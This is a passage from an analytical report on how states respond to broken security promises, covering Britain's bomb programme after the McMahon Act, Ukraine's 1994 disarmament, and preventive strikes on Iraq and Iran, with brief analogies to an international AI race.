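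Churchill and Attlee never agreed on who was at fault. Churchill thought Attlee should have confronted the Americans with the agreement before the Act passed. Attlee answered that he had had no reason to suspect the administration of hiding the agreement from its own senators.

### The decision to build a British bomb

British ministers had leaned towards a bomb of their own before the exchange broke down. In August 1945 Attlee wrote to colleagues that the answer to an atomic bomb on London was an atomic bomb on another great city. In December a cabinet committee approved a reactor at Windscale, in north-west England, to make plutonium. Britain might well have built a bomb even with American help, but the broken promise made an independent programme more urgent and more expensive.

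On 8 January 1947, Attlee and five other ministers formally authorised research and development on atomic weapons in strict secrecy. Their committee, which met only once, did not include Hugh Dalton, the Chancellor of the Exchequer, or Sir Stafford Cripps, who ran the Board of Trade. In October 1946 both had argued that the recovering economy could not afford £30–40 million over five years for a plant to enrich uranium. Ernest Bevin, the foreign secretary, prevailed over them, saying "We've got to have the bloody Union Jack on top of it".

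The evidence for that famous line is a recollection from 35 years later. According to *What's the Context?* (2022), an essay on the British government's history blog, a former official of the atomic project repeated it in a BBC programme in 1982. The minutes of the January 1947 meeting record Bevin's views in calmer language.

The essay gives several reasons for the decision. The Soviet Union was plainly interested in the bomb, and NATO was more than two years away. Ministers also wanted prestige, industrial benefits and a better chance of renewed American cooperation. They could not wait, because a weapon would take about five years to build. The decision was therefore preventive in this report's sense, since Britain was preparing for a danger it expected to grow.

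Margaret Gowing, the official historian of the British project, concluded that if Britain wanted to be sure of an atomic deterrent, it had to make one itself. Wanting to be sure is close to maxmin reasoning. The United States might well have protected Britain without a treaty, but in 1947 nothing guaranteed that it would.

The £30–40 million was an estimate for the uranium plant alone, and the whole programme certainly cost more. Attlee's governments hid the spending from Parliament, and even Churchill learned how they had done it only in December 1951, after he returned to office. Britain tested its first device off the north-west coast of Australia on 3 October 1952, and the first bomb reached the Royal Air Force in November 1953.

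### What Britain traded in 1948

While Britain worked on its bomb, it still controlled uranium ore that the Americans were running short of. The two countries had split new ore equally since July 1946, and Britain had accumulated about 3,200 tons, far more than it could use. The United States reopened talks at the end of 1947, and on 7 January 1948 the two countries and Canada agreed a modus vivendi, an informal working arrangement that did not need the Senate's approval.

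| Matter | Before the 1948 arrangement | Under the 1948 arrangement |
|---|---|---|
| Use of the bomb against others | Each country needed the other's consent | Neither needed consent |
| Post-war commercial advantages | The US President set Britain's terms | The wartime clause lapsed |
| Information | Full collaboration on paper, very little in practice | Nine agreed areas, within each country's law |
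| Uranium | Equal shares of new ore | Two years' output from the Belgian Congo to the United States, and most of Britain's stockpile |

Lovett (1948), in *Statement by the Under Secretary of State*, told a congressional committee that the exchange of information "seems to be heavily loaded in our favor". He said the British negotiators had arrived with orders not to ship a single pound of uranium. He attributed their change of mind to a frank account of the American shortage and to the argument that no Western country would be safe if American bomb production slowed. Britain's need for American aid may also have mattered, although Lovett did not mention it.

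Britain got little in return. Arneson acknowledged that the United States shared less than Britain wanted, and blamed the McMahon Act. Churchill later accused Attlee's government of giving up its say over military use to recover commercial rights, but Attlee denied any such bargain. However, the uranium would probably have lost value. Lovett expected new methods to reduce American dependence on imports eventually, so Britain might have got even less for it later.

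The loss of the consent clause was serious for Britain because it hosted American bombers. Raymond Blackburn, an independent member of parliament, told the Commons in 1951 that Britain's people would be the first targets in a war. A few months earlier, Truman had privately promised Attlee that he would not consider using the bomb without consulting Britain. Jessup (1950), in *Memorandum for the Record*, noted that Attlee asked whether to put this in writing, and that Truman refused because writing it down would not improve a man's word. American officials left the promise out of their official account of the meetings. The British kept it in their own files but deleted it from the copy they exchanged with Washington.

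### Why cooperation returned in 1958

Britain tested an atomic bomb in October 1952, but this was not enough to reopen the exchange. Four weeks later, the United States tested a hydrogen device of 10.4 megatons, and Britain was several years behind again. In April 1954 Churchill told the Commons that the two countries had no agreement to exchange information on the design or production of atomic weapons.

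That summer, the cabinet approved a British hydrogen bomb. The military chiefs argued that it would let Britain "be on terms with" the United States and Russia. Churchill also planned an official history of wartime cooperation to persuade Congress to loosen the Act, according to University of Toronto Libraries' page on the draft's origins, *December 1953-January 1954*.

The Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, on 4 October 1957, and Americans saw that Soviet rockets would soon be able to reach their cities. On 24 October President Dwight Eisenhower promised Harold Macmillan, by then prime minister, that he would seek to amend the McMahon Act. Congress changed the law on 30 June 1958, and the two governments signed the Mutual Defence Agreement on 3 July. The agreement, which Macmillan called "the Great Prize", allowed them to exchange nuclear materials, technology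 and information.

The timing suggests that Sputnik triggered Eisenhower's promise. He made it 20 days after the launch, whereas Britain had possessed atomic bombs for about four years without winning back full cooperation. A British hydrogen bomb test in May 1957 had reached only 300 kilotons, 30 per cent of its target. The first British explosion above a megaton cannot explain the promise because it came two weeks later, on 8 November, though it may have helped in Congress the following year.

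But Sputnik alarmed every American ally, and only Britain received an agreement of this scope. The amended law allowed the United States to exchange weapon design information only with an ally that had already made substantial progress in developing atomic weapons, and in 1958 only Britain met that condition. Without its own programme, Britain could hardly have qualified. Congress may have written the condition mainly to exclude other countries, in which case British capability was more a convenient dividing line than a reason to share. France tested a bomb in 1960 but gained no equally comprehensive agreement, so having a weapon was not enough to secure one.

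Other changes made sharing easier for the United States. The Soviet Union had tested an atomic bomb in 1949 and a partly thermonuclear device in 1953, so keeping secrets from Britain no longer protected an American monopoly. Eisenhower's administration already wanted more freedom under the Act in 1954, well before Sputnik. Most plausibly, British capability made Britain eligible and gave the Americans something to gain from an exchange, while Sputnik and a friendly president overcame resistance in Congress.

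Britain's nuclear expertise made it a useful partner to the United States in 1958, but in 1946 it had made Britain a potential rival. The Americans knew then that, with its scientists returning from the wartime project, Britain was the next most likely country to build a bomb, and they did not think it in their interest to help.

### Exclusion, and a race in reply

The United States withheld information and a share of control, which in the terms used earlier was mostly expropriation. American officials argued that a nuclear plant on British soil would be insecure, but the United States did not try to stop Britain's programme by force, conquer the country or choose its government. Losing the consent clause came closer to subordination, because Britain no longer had a say in a decision that could lead to its destruction. But Britain kept its political independence and used it to build the bomb.

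That explains much of Britain's response. Its position after the broken promise was tolerable, and attacking its main ally would have made no sense. Racing to build its own bomb risked money the government could not spare, but it did not risk retaliation, and the scientists returning from the American project gave ministers good reason to expect success. Ministers also did not need a worst-case rule to distrust the United States, because the exchange of information had already stopped by January 1947.

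The case offers some support for the idea that a leader is more likely to keep its promises if a laggard can resume racing, but the effect took more than a decade to appear and depended partly on the Soviet launch of Sputnik. Britain also had time to catch up because the American lead never became a decisive strategic advantage. The United States still needed uranium, allies and air bases.

Renewed cooperation made Britain dependent on the United States again. In December 1962 the Kennedy administration cancelled Skybolt, an American missile that Britain had arranged to buy for its bombers, and Macmillan had to ask for Polaris submarine missiles instead. At the end of that month his defence minister told colleagues that Britain could not afford to develop its own insurance system from scratch.

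## Ukraine and the security assurances of 1994

Britain responded to a broken promise by building a nuclear force, whereas Ukraine gave up the nuclear weapons left on its territory when the Soviet Union collapsed in 1991. The arsenal was the world's third largest, and by June 1996 Ukraine had handed over every warhead in return for fuel, money and written promises. Russia broke the most important of those promises in 2014 and again, on a far larger scale, in 2022.

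The timing of Ukraine's bargain resembles that of a benefit-sharing settlement, although the bargain did not concern a share of future wealth. Ukraine gave up its main source of bargaining power within a few years, and its security then depended on how a stronger neighbour behaved.

### Warheads for fuel and promises

According to *The Trilateral Process* (Pifer, 2011), a history by a former American ambassador to Ukraine, the arsenal comprised about 1,900 strategic warheads, for missiles and bombers that could reach the United States, and some 2,500 shorter-range tactical ones. The tactical warheads had left for Russia by May 1992. The strategic warheads took longer because the government in Kyiv first wanted to know what would protect the country without them. It also wanted payment for the uranium in them, help with the cost of dismantling missiles and silos, and a say in how the work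 was done.

Russia and Ukraine could not settle these questions alone, and a deal they reached in September 1993 collapsed almost immediately. The United States then joined the talks. On 14 January 1994 Presidents Bill Clinton, Boris Yeltsin and Leonid Kravchuk signed the *January 14 Trilateral Statement* (1994) in Moscow. Within ten months, Russia was to deliver reactor fuel containing 100 tons of low-enriched uranium, and Ukraine was to send at least 200 warheads to Russia, where Ukrainian observers would monitor their dismantling. The United States promised Ukraine at least $175 million towards disarmament. By April 1996 it had set aside almost $400 million, according to a White House fact sheet that accompanies the US Department of State's *The US-Russia-Ukraine Trilateral Statement and Annex* (1994).

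This part of the bargain was largely self-enforcing, because warheads and fuel moved in parallel. If Russia had stopped delivering fuel, Ukraine could have stopped shipping warheads. Kravchuk had already used this kind of leverage in March 1992, when he halted the transfers of tactical weapons because he had no proof that Russia was dismantling them. The transfers resumed within about a month, after Russia agreed to let Ukrainians monitor the work. The promise to respect Ukraine's borders had no such protection, because Russia would have to keep it for decades after the last warhead had gone, when Ukraine would have nothing left to withhold.

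### What the Budapest Memorandum requires

Ukraine joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty on 5 December 1994. The same day, in Budapest, it signed the *Memorandum on security assurances in connection with Ukraine's accession to the Treaty* (1994) with Russia, the United States and Britain. The Budapest Memorandum has six short clauses. In the first five, the three nuclear powers "reaffirm" commitments, some of which draw on the United Nations Charter and the 1975 Helsinki Final Act on European security.

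| Clause | Commitment to Ukraine | Later events |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Respect its independence, sovereignty and existing borders | Russia annexed Crimea in 2014 and claimed four more regions in 2022 |
| 2 | Refrain from the threat or use of force | Russia used force in 2014 and launched a full-scale invasion in 2022 |
| 3 | Refrain from economic coercion meant to subordinate Ukraine | Russia imposed trade sanctions in 2013 to keep Ukraine from an agreement with the European Union |
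| 4 | Seek immediate action by the UN Security Council if Ukraine suffers aggression "in which nuclear weapons are used" | Russia has fought with conventional weapons |
| 5 | Refrain from using nuclear weapons against Ukraine, unless it joins a nuclear power in an attack | Russia has made nuclear threats but no nuclear attack |
| 6 | Consult if a question arises about these commitments | Russia stayed away from consultations in March 2014 |

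The memorandum prohibited subordination in several ways, but provided no court, penalty or duty of defence to back the prohibition.

Only Clause 4 requires anyone to help Ukraine. On the usual reading, a conventional invasion does not trigger it. A lawyer for Ukraine could argue that the phrase about nuclear weapons applies only to threats, so any act of aggression would trigger the clause. Even then, the signatories would only have to seek action from the Security Council, where Russia has a veto.

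The English title refers to "assurances", while the Ukrainian and Russian titles use words that mean "guarantees", and all three versions are equally valid. Euromaidan Press (2014) explained that Ukraine had wanted guarantees, meaning an alliance-type commitment, which none of the other signatories was prepared to make. The Macdonald-Laurier Institute, a Canadian think tank, reports that the United States and Britain consider their duties limited largely because they gave assurances rather than guarantees.

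The choice between "assurances" and "guarantees" probably matters less than this dispute suggests. None of the clauses obliges a signatory to defend Ukraine, so a judge would have found little to enforce under either word. The vague wording may have made the document easier to sign, since Ukraine's leaders could present it at home as a guarantee while Washington took on no new military obligation. American officials also encouraged high expectations. In a 1994 joint statement with Kravchuk, printed in the *Public Papers of the Presidents of the United States* (1994), Clinton described Ukraine's sovereignty and territorial integrity as "of key importance to the United States".

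### The debate over keeping the weapons

During the negotiations, the American political scientist John Mearsheimer argued in *The Case for a Ukrainian Nuclear Deterrent* (1993) that Ukraine should keep its nuclear weapons. He estimated that Russia had about three times Ukraine's military potential, so a conventional army could only delay defeat. He thought no Western country would seriously promise to defend Ukraine, and that extending NATO so far east would enrage Russia. He therefore considered nuclear weapons the only reliable deterrent. He expected relations between Russia and Ukraine to deteriorate and listed control of Crimea among the disputes that could cause trouble.

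Mearsheimer recognised that Russia might attack before a Ukrainian nuclear force was ready. He calculated that if a surprise attack destroyed all of Ukraine's bombers and 90 per cent of its 176 long-range missiles, the 18 remaining missiles would carry 128 warheads. If only a tenth of those reached Russian cities, about 13 explosions would devastate the country. Russia could never be sure of avoiding this, so he expected it to protest and then adjust.

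The calculation assumes that Ukraine could fire the missiles. Mearsheimer himself wrote that it supposedly had neither the authority nor the capability to do so, though he pointed to hints from Kravchuk and to a command system that Ukraine was developing. According to Pifer, a launch needed orders from both the Russian missile headquarters and the Ukrainian president. Kravchuk did not always know where the weapons were. In May 1992 he told reporters in Washington that about half of the tactical warheads had left Ukraine, and the next day he said that nearly all had.

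Shortly after independence, Ukrainian officials had studied whether to keep a nuclear force. Senior officers of the army that ran the missiles met officials from the foreign and defence ministries for a day. The officers said that the warheads would last no more than 10 to 15 years, and that many would expire by the end of the 1990s. Ukraine could maintain missiles, but it had no test site, no data from Soviet tests and no obvious way to dispose of old warheads. A full nuclear infrastructure would cost billions of dollars, perhaps tens of billions. The officials also could not see how nuclear weapons would help with the political pressure they expected from Moscow. Pifer suggests that the government kept the review secret because publishing it would have weakened its bargaining position.

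Steven Miller replied to Mearsheimer in the same issue of *Foreign Affairs*. He acknowledged in the opening that the case for a deterrent was not trivial. In a passage quoted in Brooks's 1997 article *Dueling Realisms*, Miller argued that nuclear weapons are expensive for most states, that even a medium-sized force would be painful for Kyiv, and that keeping one would damage Western aid and trade. He counted that damage as a loss of security too, because economic strength is part of national power.

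Some Ukrainians thought the weapons threatened their independence, because Moscow controlled the strategic systems and keeping them would have tied Ukraine to Russia. The Arms Control Association's *Ukraine's Nuclear Predicament and the Nonproliferation Regime* quotes the diplomat Volodymyr Vasylenko as saying that a nuclear Ukraine "could not have full independence". Sinovets and Budjeryn, who studied Ukrainian and American archives, found that Ukraine's early intention to disarm developed into a claim to own the weapons, while American leaders assumed it wanted a deterrent against Russia. Mearsheimer had called a nuclear Ukraine inevitable, but within a year Kravchuk had agreed to give up the arsenal.

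### Acting on what is possible or on what is probable

Brooks used the case to test a division among realists, the scholars who explain world politics mainly by competition for power and security. Neorealists, the followers of Kenneth Waltz, assume that a state responds to the mere possibility of attack, because war can destroy it, other governments' intentions are uncertain and can change, and it can depend only on its own defences. On this view, a state never accepts extra military risk for the sake of prosperity. Brooks contrasts this with what he calls postclassical realism, in which states respond to the probability of attack and may accept a small risk in return for a large economic gain.

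The two views lead to different conclusions about preventive war. A state that guards against every possible threat has reason to cripple a rising power in case it turns aggressive. Because preventive war is itself costly and dangerous, a state that weighs probabilities attacks only if there is a significant chance that the rising power will use force once dominant.

Brooks suggests that neorealist states follow "minimax", which ignores probabilities much as Wald's rule does. A government that uses maxmin expected utility behaves like such a state only when it can't put a low upper limit on the danger. Brooks also mentions psychological research suggesting that people will pay far more to cut the risk of a catastrophe from 10 per cent to zero than from 20 to 10 per cent. A government with the same preference might look like a worst-case planner without following any worst-case rule.

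In Brooks's account, Ukraine chose prosperity over military security. The United States had pledged more than $900 million in direct aid, Russia offered fuel worth an estimated $1 billion and relief from a multibillion-dollar energy debt, and Ukraine would have lost access to Western markets if it had kept the nuclear weapons. Brooks called the decision a marked anomaly for neorealism.

Ukraine's disarmament is a weaker test than he supposed. If Ukraine could not fire the missiles, it gave up less security than he assumed, and a government preoccupied with the worst case might have made the same trade. Such a government would also have had to consider the worst that could follow from refusing, including a Russian attack on the silos. Mearsheimer, whom Brooks treats as a leading neorealist, applied worst-case reasoning to Russia's intentions but not to the risks of Ukraine keeping the weapons.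 A war between two nuclear-armed neighbours would have been worse than any conventional invasion, but he argued that the danger was small enough to accept, and called it a "Faustian bargain".

Brooks expected neorealists to reply that states which ignored their theory would eventually suffer for it. He objected that a prediction with no deadline can never be proved wrong. Russia's invasions of Ukraine in 2014 and 2022 look like the kind of harm neorealists had in mind, but they support the theory only if Ukraine would have been safer with the nuclear weapons it gave up.

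### The breaches and the response

Russian troops seized Crimea in February and March 2014, and Russia then backed an armed revolt in eastern Ukraine. President Vladimir Putin suggested that Ukraine's change of government had created a new state and that Russia had made no binding promises to it. The memorandum does not make its commitments depend on who governs in Kyiv, but it also names no one to settle such a dispute. On 5 March the American, British and Ukrainian foreign ministers met in Paris under the consultation clause, without their Russian counterpart. Ten days later, Russia vetoed a Security Council resolution on Crimea that 13 of the 15 members supported.

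The United States and its European allies imposed sanctions but were slow to send arms. In December 2014, further sanctions and defensive weapons were still only possibilities, according to a newsletter report in *Expert* (Jacobson and Bradley, 2014). Ukraine had made little use of the memorandum before registering it with the United Nations in October 2014, almost 20 years after signing it. Brookings' *Getting Rid of Nukes*, an essay for the twentieth anniversary of the Trilateral Statement, noted that Kyiv had never invoked the memorandum, even during a dispute over Tuzla Island in 2003 or the trade sanctions of 2013.

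President Volodymyr Zelensky invoked the memorandum's consultation clause at a security conference in Munich on 19 February 2022. He said that Ukraine had tried three times since 2014 to arrange consultations, and that if a fourth attempt failed it would have reason to doubt the whole 1994 settlement. Russia invaded five days later and vetoed another Security Council resolution the day after that. The United States and Britain kept their troops out of the war but supplied weapons, intelligence and money on a scale the memorandum did not require.

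Russia did not have a decisive strategic advantage in 2014 or 2022. Other countries could and did punish it heavily, but the prospect of punishment did not deter Putin. A promisor can therefore break a promise long before it escapes all outside pressure, because other powers may be unwilling to fight for someone else's agreement.

People still dispute the causes of the breach. Mearsheimer (2014) argued in *Why the Ukraine Crisis Is the West's Fault* that the United States and its European allies shared responsibility because their policies had provoked Putin. If he was right, whether Russia kept its promise depended partly on the actions of states that Ukraine did not control. That would not excuse the breach, since the memorandum contained no exception for provocation by other states.

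### Whether refusing would have been safer

After 2014, many people concluded that Ukraine should never have accepted assurances. Budjeryn (2016), in *Was Ukraine's Nuclear Disarmament a Blunder?*, condemned Russia's breach but called the popular account of the disarmament a "facile narrative" that leaves out important facts. The Lugar Center's *The Role of Nuclear Weapons During the Crisis in Ukraine* gives practical reasons to doubt that the Soviet weapons would have deterred Russia. Using nuclear weapons over the almost bloodless seizure of Crimea would have invited Ukraine's destruction, and Moscow would have known that.

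Had Ukraine refused the deal in 1994, it would have had to try to take full control of the arsenal and replace its ageing warheads under economic pressure. It might have gained the deterrent Mearsheimer wanted but ended up poor and isolated, or it might have failed and been attacked by Russia in the 1990s, with little Western sympathy. Mearsheimer himself warned that a quarrel with Washington over the weapons could encourage Russia to strike, since the United States had tolerated Israel's 1981 raid on an Iraqi nuclear site.

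An example using the same floors as before shows how much the choice depends on the worst outcome of refusing. Suppose peace under the settlement is worth 80 to Ukraine, and a later invasion in which the West helps is worth 20. A working deterrent, after its costs, is worth 65, and an early attack that Ukraine faces alone is worth 5. If Ukraine is sure of only a 30 per cent chance that Russia will keep its word, the settlement has a floor of 38. Refusing is better only if Ukraine is also sure of at least a 55 per cent chance of completing the deterrent unharmed. Even if Russia were certain to cheat, Ukraine would need to be sure of at least a 25 per cent chance of completing it.

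These thresholds depend heavily on Western help, which nobody had promised in 1994. If Ukraine expected to face a later invasion alone too, and valued that outcome at 5, the first threshold would fall to about 38 per cent. If it was also certain that Russia would cheat, any chance of completing the deterrent would justify refusing. Ukraine's leaders could reasonably doubt the promise and still prefer the deal, because it opened the way to relations with the West, and such help would depend on those relations. Pifer notes that by the end of the 1990s Ukraine was among the largest recipients of American aid.

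The case therefore offers clearer support for exchanging concessions in stages, and for strengthening the position a party would be in if the promise failed, than for never accepting assurances. That rule is too broad, since it applies best to a party that has a capability it can use and maintain. A laggard with a working AI programme may have more to lose by giving it up than Ukraine had, because its engineers don't need a rival's permission to run it.

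### What Ukraine asked for in 2025 and 2026

Ukraine's recent requests address many gaps in the 1994 text. In December 2025 Zelensky offered to drop the country's bid to join NATO in return for binding American guarantees modelled on Article 5, the alliance's mutual defence clause. He also wanted guarantees from European states, Canada and Japan. He said the guarantees in the American draft would last 15 years and that he had asked President Donald Trump for up to 50. He wanted the US Congress to ratify them, which the 1994 memorandum had not required because it took effect on signature. In January 2026 Britain and France signed a declaration of intent with Ukraine to station troops there after a ceasefire, although Russia had repeatedly rejected any such deployment.

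Even an Article 5 guarantee leaves room for judgement, since it obliges each ally to take "such action as it deems necessary". Its credibility comes largely from joint planning and troops already in place, which would make it hard for an ally to stay out of a war. The draft peace plan that Zelensky published in December 2025 also provided for a peacetime Ukrainian army of 800,000. That army could still fight if every foreign promise failed, although Ukraine would need foreign money to pay for it.

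## Attacks on suspected weapons programmes in Iraq and Iran

Mearsheimer thought Russia might attack Ukraine if it kept its nuclear weapons. Ukraine gave them up, but other governments have used force against weapons programmes they feared. The United States and a few allies invaded Iraq in 2003. Israel and the United States bombed Iran in June 2025 and went to war with it again in February 2026.

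The attackers were far stronger than their targets, whereas a state that lags in AI would be the weaker side. But their reasoning was similar, because they also acted preventively against a danger whose probability they did not know.

### The case for invading Iraq

The fear of an Iraqi bomb had a real basis. After the Gulf War of 1991, inspectors found a secret nuclear programme much larger than Western intelligence agencies had believed. Inspectors left Iraq in 1998, and for four years nobody outside the country could check what it was doing. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, American officials worried that a hostile state might pass a nuclear, chemical or biological weapon to terrorists.

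President George W. Bush's *National Security Strategy* of September 2002 turned this worry into doctrine. It held that a greater threat made a stronger case for acting first, "even if uncertainty remains as to the time and place of the enemy's attack". It called this pre-emption. In the Carnegie Council's *The Enduring False Promise of Preventive War, with Scott A. Silverstone* (2019), Silverstone, a political scientist at the US Military Academy, objected to the word because the debate over Iraq was about what Saddam Hussein might do years later.

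The best-known statement of the worst-case view is a remark by Vice President Dick Cheney, reported in Ron Suskind's *The One Percent Doctrine* (2006). In November 2001, Cheney said that if there was a 1 per cent chance that Pakistani scientists were helping al-Qaeda to get a nuclear weapon, "we have to treat it as a certainty in terms of our response". The remark is evidence of a way of thinking in the White House, but it was not an estimate about Iraq.

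The estimates for Iraq were much higher than 1 per cent. In October 2002 the American intelligence agencies jointly judged, with high confidence, that Iraq was continuing and expanding its weapons programmes. With moderate confidence, they judged that it had no nuclear weapon yet but would probably have one between 2007 and 2009. The State Department's intelligence bureau dissented on the nuclear programme because it found no compelling case that Iraq was making a comprehensive effort to build a bomb.

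The agencies were far less sure that Saddam would use such weapons against the United States. George Tenet, the director of the CIA, sent the Senate a letter containing a declassified exchange in which a senior intelligence official said an unprovoked Iraqi attack was unlikely in the foreseeable future. The official said the likelihood was "pretty high" that Saddam would use chemical or biological weapons if the United States attacked first. On this evidence, an invasion made the use of these weapons more likely in the short run. On the day of Tenet's letter, Bush told an audience in Cincinnati that America could not wait for final proof, which might come as a mushroom cloud.

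### What the invasion found and what it cost

Iraq let inspectors back in November 2002. On 7 March 2003 Mohamed ElBaradei, head of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the United Nations' nuclear watchdog, told the Security Council that three months of intrusive inspections had found no evidence that Iraq had revived its nuclear weapons programme. The invasion began less than two weeks later.

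The Iraq Survey Group, a large American-led team, then searched the country. In its 2004 final report, under Charles Duelfer, the group concluded that Saddam had ended the nuclear programme in 1991 and that Iraq's ability to restart it had declined since then. The team found old chemical shells but no militarily significant stockpiles. It also concluded that Saddam hoped to rebuild his weapons capability once sanctions ended, and that he had kept others uncertain about what he had partly to deter Iran. Supporters of the war can cite his hope of rebuilding, but the threat was much less immediate than officials had thought.

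Before the war, the White House budget director, Mitch Daniels, expected it to cost $50–60 billion. Cheney said on television that Iraqis would greet American troops as liberators. In 2023 the political scientist Neta Crawford, writing for Brown University's Costs of War project, put the American cost of the wars in Iraq and Syria at about $1.8 trillion, or $2.9 trillion including veterans' care up to 2050. She estimated that 550,000 to 580,000 people had been killed in the two countries. Her totals include the later war against Islamic State and the Syrian civil war, so the invasion did not cause all of these deaths. About 4,500 American service members died in Iraq.

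### How a state can rationally attack an unarmed rival

In the models of Fearon and Powell, power shifts by itself, as when one economy grows faster than another. *Known Unknowns* (2014), by the political scientists Alexandre Debs and Nuno Monteiro, observes that most large and sudden shifts instead come from a decision to arm, which changes the result. If everyone can see the decision, a weaker state knows that its rival would attack before a decisive weapon was ready, so it does not start building one. If the weapon would matter too little to be worth a war, the rival lets the state arm. Either way there is peace, so preventive war requires uncertainty about whether the other side is arming.

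Suppose, in a simplified version of their model, that a secret weapon would gain the weaker state 50 at the stronger state's expense, and that the weaker state must spend 5 to build it. A war would stop the programme, but the weaker state would lose 30 and the stronger state 10. The stronger state attacks if it finds proof of a programme. Even without proof, attacking is worthwhile when the chance of a hidden programme is above 20 per cent, because the stronger state loses 10 by attacking and may avoid losing 50.

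Neither side can settle on a predictable policy. The weaker state would try to arm in secret if the stronger one never attacked without proof. If the stronger state always attacked, the weaker one would gain nothing by arming, so there would be no reason to attack. In the only stable outcome, each side chooses at random, with probabilities that leave the other no better option.

| Chance of detecting a secret programme | Cost of war to the stronger state | Chance that the weaker state arms | Chance of attack when there is no proof | Share of these attacks that hit a state with no programme |
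|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 per cent | 10 | 26 per cent | 81 per cent | 80 per cent |
| 30 per cent | 5 | 14 per cent | 81 per cent | 90 per cent |
| 60 per cent | 10 | None | None | No attacks |

The less the stronger state loses by going to war, the more often it attacks by mistake. If it loses only 5, a 10 per cent suspicion is enough to justify war, so nine in ten attacks made without proof hit a state that has no programme. Debs and Monteiro likewise conclude from their full model that the more effective preventive war is, the more likely it is to fall on a state that is not arming. In the last row, better detection removes the problem entirely because the weaker state no longer finds the gamble worthwhile.

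They apply this argument to the invasion of Iraq. American leaders expected an easy victory over a weak army, and after September 2001 they thought a nuclear-armed Iraq would be very dangerous. They also doubted they would detect a weapons programme in time. On this account, the United States could rationally attack without conclusive evidence, and the commitment problem alone doesn't explain the war.

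The model is better at explaining why the war was fought than at justifying it. An official who started with an even chance that Iraq was rebuilding its programme, and thought inspectors would detect an existing programme nine times out of ten, should have lowered that probability to about 9 per cent after they found nothing, which is below the example's threshold of 20 per cent. The model also assumes that the attacker knows what a war will cost. If the cost in the example were 50 instead of 10, the war would not be worth fighting even against a state that was certainly arming. Daniels's estimate of the Iraq war's cost was wrong by a factor of about 30.

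### The bargain with Iran

Under the Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action, its July 2015 nuclear deal with six powers, Iran agreed to enrich uranium to no more than 3.67 per cent of the fissile isotope U-235 and to keep no more than 300 kg of the enriched uranium. That level is enough for power stations, but a bomb needs about 90 per cent. In return, the other side lifted sanctions on Iran's oil and banks. Most of the limits would have expired after 10 or 15 years.

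Between January 2016 and May 2019, inspectors could carry out the checks the agreement required, according to the IAEA's *Verification and monitoring in the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025). The agency repeatedly reported in those years that Iran's stock of enriched uranium was within the limit. President Donald Trump withdrew the United States from the agreement on 8 May 2018, objecting to its expiry dates and to its failure to cover Iran's missiles and allied militias. The United States reimposed sanctions that also threatened foreign companies trading with Iran, so the European signatories could not deliver the promised business on their own.

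This was expropriation, and it happened while Iran was still complying with the agreement. The agreement had a mechanism for reimposing UN sanctions if Iran cheated, but nothing comparable to bind the United States. Iran's protection was that its engineers still knew how to enrich uranium, it still had centrifuges, and the text recorded that it would treat new sanctions as grounds to stop meeting its commitments.

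Iran waited a year before using that protection. From 8 May 2019 it abandoned its commitments one at a time, and on 23 February 2021 it stopped implementing them altogether. In June 2022 it removed the IAEA's monitoring equipment. Iran International's *Iran is only non-nuclear armed state enriching uranium to 60%, IAEA says* (2025) reported in March 2025 that the stock of uranium enriched to 60 per cent had risen from 182 kg to 275 kg in one quarter. The IAEA estimated that the stock had reached 440.9 kg by 13 June 2025, enough for ten bombs by one of the agency's yardsticks if Iran enriched it further.

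Both governments could give a consistent account of these events. Two weeks before the attack, Fortune (2025) quoted a statement in which Iran claimed a legal right to enrich uranium and cited a religious decree against nuclear weapons by its supreme leader, Ali Khamenei. Iran also accused the inspectors of ignoring the American withdrawal. Western powers replied that enrichment to 60 per cent had no civil explanation, Kayhan Life reported, although the IAEA had no credible indication of a coordinated weapons programme. According to MyJoyOnline, American intelligence and the IAEA have long believed that Iran had such a programme and halted it in 2003.

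Both accounts are incomplete. The United States broke the deal first, withdrawing while inspectors were finding Iran within its limits. But the withdrawal did not require Iran to enrich uranium to 60 per cent or remove monitoring cameras, and these steps gave its enemies their best argument for an attack. If Iran's leaders meant the stockpile as a bargaining chip, they may have relied on its expected value in negotiations and given too little thought to the worst response it could provoke.

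The deal also complicates the advice that a laggard should keep a fallback in case the promise fails. Iran's fallback let it resume enrichment after the promise failed, so unlike Ukraine in 2014, it was not helpless. But the same capability made it a target. A laggard in AI that keeps its engineers and chips as a fallback might face a similar danger if the leader can't tell whether it is preparing to race.

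### The strikes of June 2025

On 12 June 2025 the IAEA's governing board found Iran in non-compliance with its inspection obligations. Iran told the agency the same day that it would open a new enrichment plant at Isfahan, and inspectors planned to visit the next morning. Israel attacked on 13 June, and the visit never took place. American bombers joined on 22 June, mainly to hit the deeply buried plant at Fordow. Iran fired missiles at Israel and, after giving warning, at an American base in Qatar. The fighting ended on 24 June.

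Al-Monitor (2025) reported that the attacks destroyed one of Iran's three working enrichment plants and at least badly damaged the other two. Before the strikes, the three plants held more than 20,000 centrifuges. The attacks also hit workshops that made centrifuge parts and a facility that could produce uranium metal, which is used in the core of a nuclear bomb.

Estimates of the delay varied widely, partly because officials were measuring different things. Within days, American newspapers reported a leaked preliminary assessment by the Pentagon's Defense Intelligence Agency that put it at a few months. The CIA's director, John Ratcliffe, responded that Iran would need years to rebuild several key facilities, and a Pentagon spokesman estimated one to two years, probably closer to two. Israel's Atomic Energy Commission put the delay at many years. Rafael Grossi, the head of the IAEA, thought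 that Iran could have some centrifuges running again within months. Rebuilding a whole industry is a different task from enriching an existing stock for a few bombs, so the estimates do not necessarily contradict one another.

None of these estimates establishes what happened to the 440.9 kg. Inspectors had access to the enrichment plants until shortly before the bombing. Afterwards the IAEA withdrew its staff, and Iran passed a law suspending cooperation. More than a year later the agency still could not establish the stock's size, composition or location, according to EconoTimes' *IAEA Chief Presses Iran for Access as Uranium Stockpile Remains Unverified* (2026). *IAEA unable to verify Iran's uranium stockpile* (Weiss, 2026) reports that no inspector has ever seen the plant Iran declared at Isfahan. Diplomats suspect the plant is inside a tunnel complex where satellites have recorded vehicles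 moving.

In terms of Debs and Monteiro's model, the strikes lowered the chance of detecting a secret programme, which makes both secret arming and further attacks more likely. The case fits the model imperfectly, because Iran had built up its stock in view of inspectors and the threat of war did not deter it. Perhaps Iran's leaders thought it was safe to stop just short of a weapon. The last step was the hidden one, and the attackers were not confident they would detect it in time.

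### The war of 2026

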